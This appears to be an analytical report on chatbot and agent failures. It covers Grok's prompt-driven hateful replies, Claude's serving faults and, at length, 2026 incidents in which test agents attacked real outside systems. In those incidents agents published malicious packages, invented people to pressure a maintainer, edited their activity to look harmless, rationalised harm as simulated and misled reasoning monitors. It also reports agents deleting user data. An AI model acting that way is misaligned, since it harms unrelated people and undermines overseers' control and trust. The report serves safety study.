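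xAI later gave a different cause, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company said, an update to code "upstream" of Grok had unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

### How xAI found the lines responsible

xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations. In a prompt ablation, engineers collect inputs that produced the failure, in this case posts and threads on X, and run them again with the full prompt. They then delete one line, repeat the runs and compare the failure rates. If f(S) is the failure rate with a set of lines S, the measured effect of line i is

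Δᵢ = f(all lines) − f(all lines except i).

The weights stay the same throughout, so a run takes only seconds or minutes.

Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

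This explanation fits much of what happened. In a thread full of antisemitic posts, a bot that copies the tone and is allowed to offend is likely to write more of them. Copying a user's tone is often harmless, though. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public conversations with Grok, includes one in which Grok swore back at a hostile user while giving a factual explanation of what boiling water does to muscle. The explanation accounts less well for the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok made unprompted.

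xAI published no failure rates, so we can't tell how much each line contributed or whether any one of them was enough by itself. The update had added 11 instructions in all, which would take 11 tests to delete one at a time. But that would miss any two lines that could each cause the failure alone, and testing every combination would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 tests. A cheaper approach is to start with none of the lines and add them back singly and in pairs, which takes 66.

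xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, deleted the outdated instructions and suspended Grok's replies at nearly the same time, so the end of the outbreak does not show which prompt change had caused it. xAI restored permission for politically incorrect answers on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, and no comparable outbreak seems to have followed. The line was probably not enough to cause the failure on its own, although by then xAI had also introduced a new model and a check for hate speech, which could have prevented another outbreak.

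### Whether the model mattered

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". In a narrow sense this is probably true, since the update changed the instructions and not the weights. xAI added that the failure had not affected any other service that used its Grok models, as one would expect if the fault lay in one product's prompt.

But none of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or Nazis. The model had to supply that content, and a different model might have responded to the same lines with ordinary rudeness. Before xAI had explained the posts, Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quoted Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, who thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the published prompt line. He said he would try to prevent hateful output through fine-tuning, or at least with a separate detector.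 The ablation is evidence against a training change as the trigger, but it does not answer his objection that a model with good safeguards should not need the right prompt to avoid praising Hitler. The instructions and the training may both have contributed, as with OpenAI's "Nerdy" prompt.

A direct test would give several vendors' models the same threads with and without the three lines. For Grok and one other model, the quantity of interest is

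D = [f(Grok, lines) − f(Grok, no lines)] − [f(other, lines) − f(other, no lines)],

where f is again the failure rate. If D were close to zero for most other models, xAI's claim would hold in the stronger sense. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Related experiments suggest that prompts affect every vendor's models, but not equally. In *Don't Change My View* (2025), Kröger and Barkett gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 short prompts that described them as, for example, Christian believers or members of a community that believed a conspiracy theory. In at least 94% of cases, they could tell from the answers that the prompt had changed. This shows that the answers shifted, but not that they became hateful. Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found the guardrails against politicisation easy to circumvent in most of them, but not in Google's Gemini or Claude Sonnet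 4. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) drew antisemitic text from several vendors' models, though GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the same treatment.

The three lines would therefore probably have made most chatbots ruder, but whether a chatbot went on to praise Hitler would depend heavily on its training. This is a guess from indirect evidence and could be wrong about any particular model.

The closest thing to a replication is a New York Times test of Grok's politics. The newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, which lets outside software use the model directly, and supplied system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Grok declined to say which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016 when given the prompt from May, but named the left when given the one from early July. By 11 July, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the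 right and about a third to the left, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of Grok's political slant, and that they were a clumsy way to control it. It doesn't replicate the events of 8 July, because the newspaper tested Grok's opinions on standard questions, not its replies to hateful threads with the outdated instructions in place.

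### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. When a user asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison and others reproduced this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). No line in Grok's published prompt explained the fault. The prompt told the model to consult sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk's opinions.

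When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer based on a range of sources. The news agency AFP ran its own tests, reported by SpaceDaily, and found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases.

xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and looked up what the company or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. The searches and the visible reasoning give this some support. xAI added a line telling Grok to answer from its own "independent analysis", and also said that a fix to the model itself was in the works. The company thus seems to have accepted that the prompt was only where it had applied the patch. Even if the new line worked, that would not show that the old prompt was to blame.

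A second fault shows how one failure can help cause another. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. The outdated instructions were gone by then, but the publicity they had caused was now part of the model's input. Willison (2025) quotes the remedy, an instruction that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity.

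### Grok's failures after July 2025

In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, for instance ranking his fitness above that of the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", but users reported such praise in answers to unrelated requests. The praise resembles Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views, but xAI published no analysis showing whether the two had the same cause.

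From December 2025, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in underwear or bikinis. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites an audit of 43 such incidents, which found that users got around the safeguards by substituting words. The auditors also argued that putting the feature behind a paywall made money from it without addressing the risk. The cause looks more like weak product safeguards than a faulty prompt.

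In July 2026, the researcher Tinh Dang reported that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code repositories, including files they had told it not to open. Product code caused the uploads, and xAI stopped them that day by changing a setting on its servers.

International Business Times UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users found that text in their X profiles could lead Grok to post offensive messages. As with the antisemitic replies and the surname, the software gave the model text that strangers had written, and that text determined the model's output. Removing the three lines in July 2025 did not change this, so it is not surprising that a similar failure followed.

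Later that month Grok sent some users long passages of gibberish. Сизов (2026) reports in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* ("Grok continues to send users nonsense") that the fault affected Grok's own website but not its account on X, and that starting a new session often fixed it. This suggests a serving fault, since refreshing the page would not usually fix bad weights. But the two services may have run different models, and TechCrunch journalists could not reproduce the problem.

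An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) says that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug, but xAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for comment. The phrase "rare temporary generation glitch" came from the Grok account, as Gizmodo noted, and that account may have had no information about the cause.

### Controlling changes to prompts

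The failures of February, May and July 2025 had different triggers. In February an employee edited the prompt without asking, in May an employee bypassed the review, and in July an update to other software added text to the prompt. xAI's fix after May targeted unauthorised edits, so it would not necessarily have stopped the July failure, which didn't require anyone to edit the published prompt. The added lines apparently never appeared in the published file, so outside readers could not catch them as they had caught the February edit.

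xAI said that it tests Grok's prompt and tools before a release, including against the kinds of users found on X. Such a test can miss a fault like this one if it uses the intended prompt while the live bot receives a different one. The safer practice is to test the complete input, after all the product's software has added its part. If xAI's accounts are accurate, the most likely shared root cause is a release process that allowed untested text to reach a public bot. Each repair dealt with the latest way in.

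Some of the offensive text in Grok's prompts was intentional. In 2025, its website exposed the prompts for several personas, including one that told the model to be "a crazy conspiracist", according to 404 Media. A prompt reviewer at such a company therefore can't reject everything offensive and has to know which product each line is for.

Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes. In Kröger and Barkett's method, an auditor asks a fixed set of questions several times, and repeats them later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times. The p-value is

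p = shuffles that leave the averages at least as dissimilar as observed / all shuffles,

and the auditor reports a change if p is below 0.05.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version edited to favour conservative Christian views. The test detected the edit in all 37 comparisons and gave no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. All 37 used the same edit, so the result doesn't show that the test would catch every change. Even typing errors in a prompt can set off the test, so an auditor who gets an alarm still has to find out whether the change matters.

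### Claude's serving faults in August and September 2025

Serving faults can be harder to recognise than faulty prompts. Some are obvious because the user gets no answer, as with the timeouts that were common among the 156 severe incidents at Microsoft. Others produce fluent but slightly worse answers, and users conclude that the vendor has changed the model.

Users of Claude began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the decline to three serving faults that overlapped in time.

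The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started wrongly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

Even a small share of requests can reach many people. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of n requests does so is

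1 − 0.992ⁿ,

which is about 30% for 45 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, did in fact have at least one message go astray. The errors were not independent, however. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too. Some people therefore had a bad experience for a whole session while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

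The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. The setting occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the reply, and code might contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

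The third fault had been hidden for months. To choose each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, and the serving software then picks at random among the most probable ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit and others 32-bit numbers, so the most probable token could differ between steps. The engineers added a workaround for the case they had seen.

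In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing that they had dealt with the root cause. But the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips, had a separate bug. It affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the workaround had been masking it. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90% and two wrong ones have 6% and 4%. If the software drops the right token, the probabilities of the others rise to

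6 / (6 + 4) = 60% and 4 / (6 + 4) = 40%,

so the model is certain to make a mistake, although its weights still strongly favour the right answer.

The root cause was the compiler bug, and removing the workaround triggered the failure. The bug was hard to find because it came and went with unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which had become fast enough to use.

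The company's evaluations had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages also hide rare faults. As a rough rule, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of δ in a score of p, an evaluation needs about

n = 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

questions for each version. Suppose that Claude normally answers 80% of questions correctly and that a wrong server lowers this by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by only 0.16 points, and detecting that would take about a million questions. With 16% affected, it falls by 3.2 points, and 2,500 questions are enough. Even a million questions would be useless if they did not pass through the faulty routing, and Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

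### Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026

The complaints in spring 2026 also had three causes, but in the product rather than in serving. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the first was the company's deliberate decision on 4 March to lower Claude Code's default "effort" from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model reasons before acting, and at high effort the tool sometimes seemed to freeze. Internal tests had suggested only a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it called the wrong trade-off.

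The second was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. On 26 March engineers introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code deleted it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the reuse of earlier input, so people probably reached their usage limits sooner. The error passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

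The third was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, the company tested the prompt with lines deleted one at a time, using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the limit lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

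The table shows which changes were in force when, by Anthropic's dates.

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | In sessions resumed after an hour | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | In sessions resumed after an hour | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | No | Yes |

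Someone who used Claude Code throughout would have had one problem after another, with only a short break, and could easily have taken them for a single decline. Other people's experience depended on their settings and on how long they left a session idle. The length limit was especially misleading because Anthropic introduced it on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared the new model with the previous week's model was also comparing two different prompts.

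Anthropic's evidence is stronger for some causes than for others. The programming error explains its symptoms well. The 3% result is weaker evidence because a company that runs many evaluations will find a drop in one of them by chance, and Anthropic published neither the number of evaluations nor their size. However, the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

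Some customers doubted Anthropic's entire explanation. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had first implied that users were largely to blame, and that many users suspected it of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic denies deliberately degrading its models. The head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than 3%. The two figures measure different things, and the 3% covers only one of the three changes, but the gap is large enough that there may be other causes.

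### Separating these faults from a worse model

Four comparisons can narrow down where such a fault lies.

| Comparison | What changes | What should stay the same | Likely location if the failure disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another company's platform | Machines and serving software | Weights | Serving |
| Direct access without the product | System prompt and product code | Weights and serving | Prompt or product code |
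| Rollback of one change | That change | Everything else | The change, or something it exposed |
| Prompt ablation | One line | Weights and software | That line, perhaps together with others |

Comparing platforms in 2025 would have ruled out Claude's weights as the cause of two failures. Neither the corrupted text nor the compiler bug appeared on Amazon's or Google's cloud, which also offered Claude. A failure that appears on every platform may still come from serving, because platforms can share software. The routing fault also reached Amazon's service, though at its peak it affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

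The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not Anthropic's API, which ruled out the weights and the serving software as causes. Comparing a product with the API this way requires using the same settings for both. A developer who used the API at high effort and Claude Code at medium effort would see a difference even if both were working as designed.

Anthropic's rollbacks in 2025 were not equally good evidence of what had caused the failures. The company confirmed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, but the complaints about Opus 3 were only consistent with it, and engineers never reproduced it in Sonnet 4. They reversed the change for all three models as a sensible precaution, but any later improvement in Sonnet 4 would be weak evidence that the bug had affected it. A rollback can also hide a root cause again. Restoring the December workaround would have stopped the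 errors but left the compiler bug in place.

Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and introduce riskier changes gradually. Outsiders can compare platforms and use a model directly, but they can't roll back a vendor's software. They also need the full prompt to test the effect of removing lines from it, and in July 2025 the prompt xAI had published was only part of what Grok received.

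## Agents that acted against real systems in 2026

A faulty prompt or server mainly affects what a chatbot writes, but an agent can also act through tools. In 2026, several vendors' agents attacked computer systems belonging to people unconnected with their tasks. The best-documented attacks happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, but they reached real systems and people. Most of the published evidence concerns Anthropic's models. Anthropic first blamed the test setup, then ran experiments and concluded that the models had also failed.

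In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with cyberattacks, to measure what the model could do without them.

### The incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents. In September Anthropic reported a fourth, from transcripts that the first search had missed. All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built:

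- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It copied users' data and altered some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it had obtained to enter a security company's database.
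- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once its reasoning identified the company as real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed another incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

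The conduct in AISI's case went further than in Anthropic's four cases, where the company found no attempt to hide anything or to work with other agents. When someone publicly challenged the code in AISI's case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the conduct severe.

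In October Anthropic described further unintended actions by Claude on other real websites. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of its own incident, also cites incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

### What the cases had in common

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein cautioned that they "do not establish an industry pattern". The later reports make a pattern more likely, but the disclosures were not independent. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had reported an incident. The earliest known Claude case dates from January, so the cluster of reports in the summer partly reflects when companies started looking.

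The frequency of the behaviour is also hard to estimate. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as serious. Dividing its seven affected runs by 481 million would be misleading, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and many of those did not involve hacking. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 of its own past transcripts for similar behaviour.

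AISI's test gives a more useful comparison because the models faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. A split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent. The runs were not independent, however, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs may amount to fewer than nine separate failures. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* counts all 19 actions, by two vendors' models, as a single incident.

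The table compares the conditions in the five Claude cases.

| Case | Internet access | State of the task | How the model's reasoning described its targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | The model had accidentally disabled its target and could not quit | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | A long attack on the intended target had failed | Real, but part of the exercise |
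| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Open by mistake | Unclear whether a permitted solution existed | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Open by mistake | The target had shut down | Simulated, until near the end |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Open on purpose | Solvable in some runs, apparently not in others | Often simulated |

Mill's method of agreement rules out several factors as necessary causes, because each was absent from some of the failures. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, but AISI had not told its agents this. In both Opus cases, the model never said it believed it was in a simulation. AISI found that its prompts had sometimes wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

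In all five cases, the agent had instructions to hack something, a route to the internet, no cyber filters, and no clear statement of which systems were off limits. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets with an open connection and the filters off. However, these conditions can't be sufficient, because agents didn't attack real targets in the other 112 runs of AISI's test.

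Cutting off the internet would have prevented all five incidents, so the open connection was a root cause of the harm, but cutting it would not have removed the models' readiness to attack outsiders. Isolation can also fail if a capable model keeps trying to get out, as when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment.

### Anthropic's first account

In its July account, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, they did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic described the models' mistake as "arguably" reasonable.

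The account acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that the system was real, and that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that would probably have made a human participant realise this was no longer an exercise. But it described the results as somewhat encouraging because the newest of the three models, the internal research model, was the only one that had stopped by itself, which was consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models.

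On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its main conclusion, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. The models' reasoning text often included claims that the internet was a simulation, but further experiments gave good reason to doubt that this explained their actions.

### Testing the models' stated reasons

In one experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during its run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise most of the evidence as real, but the context of the run made it much less likely to do so.

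The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

A further experiment came closer to isolating a cause. The researchers returned to the moment before the model committed to its plan, added signs that the system was real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations that mentioned the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at roughly 45%. If a mistaken belief had been driving the behaviour, correcting it should have reduced the second share. The model stopped publishing the package by the original route only when it was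 told unambiguously that it had reached the live internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in AISI's incident. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary during a long task. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Once it included about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples.

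AISI's warnings may have worked less well than Anthropic's partly because of where they appeared. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it received, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model cases. A warning in a summary might likewise become less effective as the model does more work after it, though the two teams also tested different attacks.

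Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved biased reasoning, which it defines as selectively interpreting evidence in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness, which it defines as continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar view of Mythos 5. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file of instructions for coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

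There is weaker evidence that the model's text did not reflect its internal state. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words showed signs that the model represented the environment as real. The tool's output can include fabricated details, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

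### One label, several conditions

The other Claude cases fit the same two labels, but different changes stopped the attacks. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of attempts. Adding the company's domain registration record, which pointed to a business several years old, barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7's actions therefore depended on whether it had signs that the attack was unauthorised.

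In one experiment, researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When they offered the same option later, while the model was examining whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times before and during its intrusion, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. A reliable way to quit might have prevented both incidents, although Anthropic has not replayed the Opus 4.6 case.

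The research model's decision to stop was also less encouraging than it first seemed. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

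A model's stated reasons can mislead automated monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning together with its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, but flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning. Incident records can also preserve an explanation after the company has abandoned it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments, as Anthropic did until the following week.

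### Other models in the same situation

Anthropic and AISI each built simulations to find out whether other models would behave like Mythos 5. Anthropic's scenario gave the agent a task it could solve only by going out of bounds. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios and measured, among other things, how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. This measure is narrower than Anthropic's, so AISI's figures should be lower.

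| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's simulation | Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |

The behaviour thus recurs in two vendors' models. In AISI's results, the rate rises with each newer OpenAI model, but among Anthropic's models it peaks with Mythos 5 and then falls sharply. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the OpenAI trend before the Mythos 5 analysis appeared.

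Part of the rise may come from greater skill. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasons models gave for not completing an attack. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and the two newer OpenAI models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A low rate for GPT-5.5 may therefore mean only that the model couldn't find a way to complete an attack.

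The fall among Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the purpose of the test. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The model might act differently on the real internet, though the attacks were out of scope in the simulation too.

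Anthropic's test has the same weakness. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it treated the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake in its reasoning. That was correct in this test because the environment was simulated, though it was a poor excuse for actions on the real internet. The gap between 82% and about a third is large enough to suggest a real difference between Mythos 5 and its successors, but we can't infer from it how often the newer models would attack real systems.

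### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then tried to trace the source of the biased reasoning. It ran 12 scenarios five times on each of 11 models and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, compared with 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

Seven older models, from the first Claude 4 models to Opus 4.8, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 on the test of biased reasoning, worse than Mythos 5. Yet one of them, Opus 4.6, took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the capture-the-flag simulations. Biased reasoning, at least as the test measures it, therefore can't by itself explain why Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Mythos 5's greater skill and its willingness to continue may each account for some of the difference.

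If reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common during training. Anthropic found mild forms of it, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late in training. In Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the rate stayed roughly flat. This is fairly good evidence that the rewards did not generally favour biased reasoning, but Anthropic is unsure how closely these mild forms relate to the incident.

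An average over all of training can also hide problems concentrated in a few tasks. In some tasks on a simulated website, flaws had made the intended solution unavailable, and Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or fabricated data on the grounds, correct in these tasks, that the site wasn't real. This happened in about 0.65% of the relevant tasks early in training and 0.14% late, a higher rate than in most other recent models. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may tend to conclude that it is in one when the evidence is unclear. That would explain why Mythos 5 erred in that direction, but the company has not tested the idea by training a model in a different mix of environments.

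Anthropic has better evidence about training meant to teach models when to stop. In one type of "alignment environment", engineers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic's researchers took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a version of it with a wider set of these environments. They compared that version's biased reasoning with that of the released model, which came from the same checkpoint.

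| Version | Mean biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Common checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

The score fell by 2.4 points with the additional environments and by 1.1 without them. Because both versions started from the same checkpoint, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between successive releases. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because employees found the model trained without them more usable. It now thinks the omission probably contributed to the released model's misbehaviour.

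The biased reasoning probably began before the two versions diverged, rather than with the missing environments, because the score was already 5.2 at the common checkpoint. Adding the environments reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. As with the training that reduced blackmail in tests, a remedy can reduce a behaviour without reversing its original cause.

Anthropic also considered reward hacking. Its study *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* found that a model that learns to exploit flawed training tasks can later misbehave seriously in other settings. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). None of eight production models did so in any run.

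This shows that training a model to reward hack can make such an attack much more likely. It doesn't explain Mythos 5, one of the eight models that never carried out the attack. It also can't show what happened at OpenAI, because Anthropic trained the variant to exploit its tasks but had no comparable information about how OpenAI trained the models in the real incident. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape a sandbox (an enclosed test environment), but hasn't confirmed this. In July AISI reported cheating, a related behaviour, in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

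Anthropic did not identify a single root cause. AISI suspects training that favours completing tasks, but calls its evidence indirect because it lacked detailed information about how the vendors train their models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is well placed to examine the causes further because Anthropic agreed to give it transcripts from before and after the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for an independent review.

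### Deletions of data in ordinary use

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But coding agents have destroyed data during ordinary work. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database although he had told it to make no changes. In the same month Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, lost another user's files after it did not detect that one of its commands had failed. An agent in the coding tool Cursor also deleted data in April 2026.

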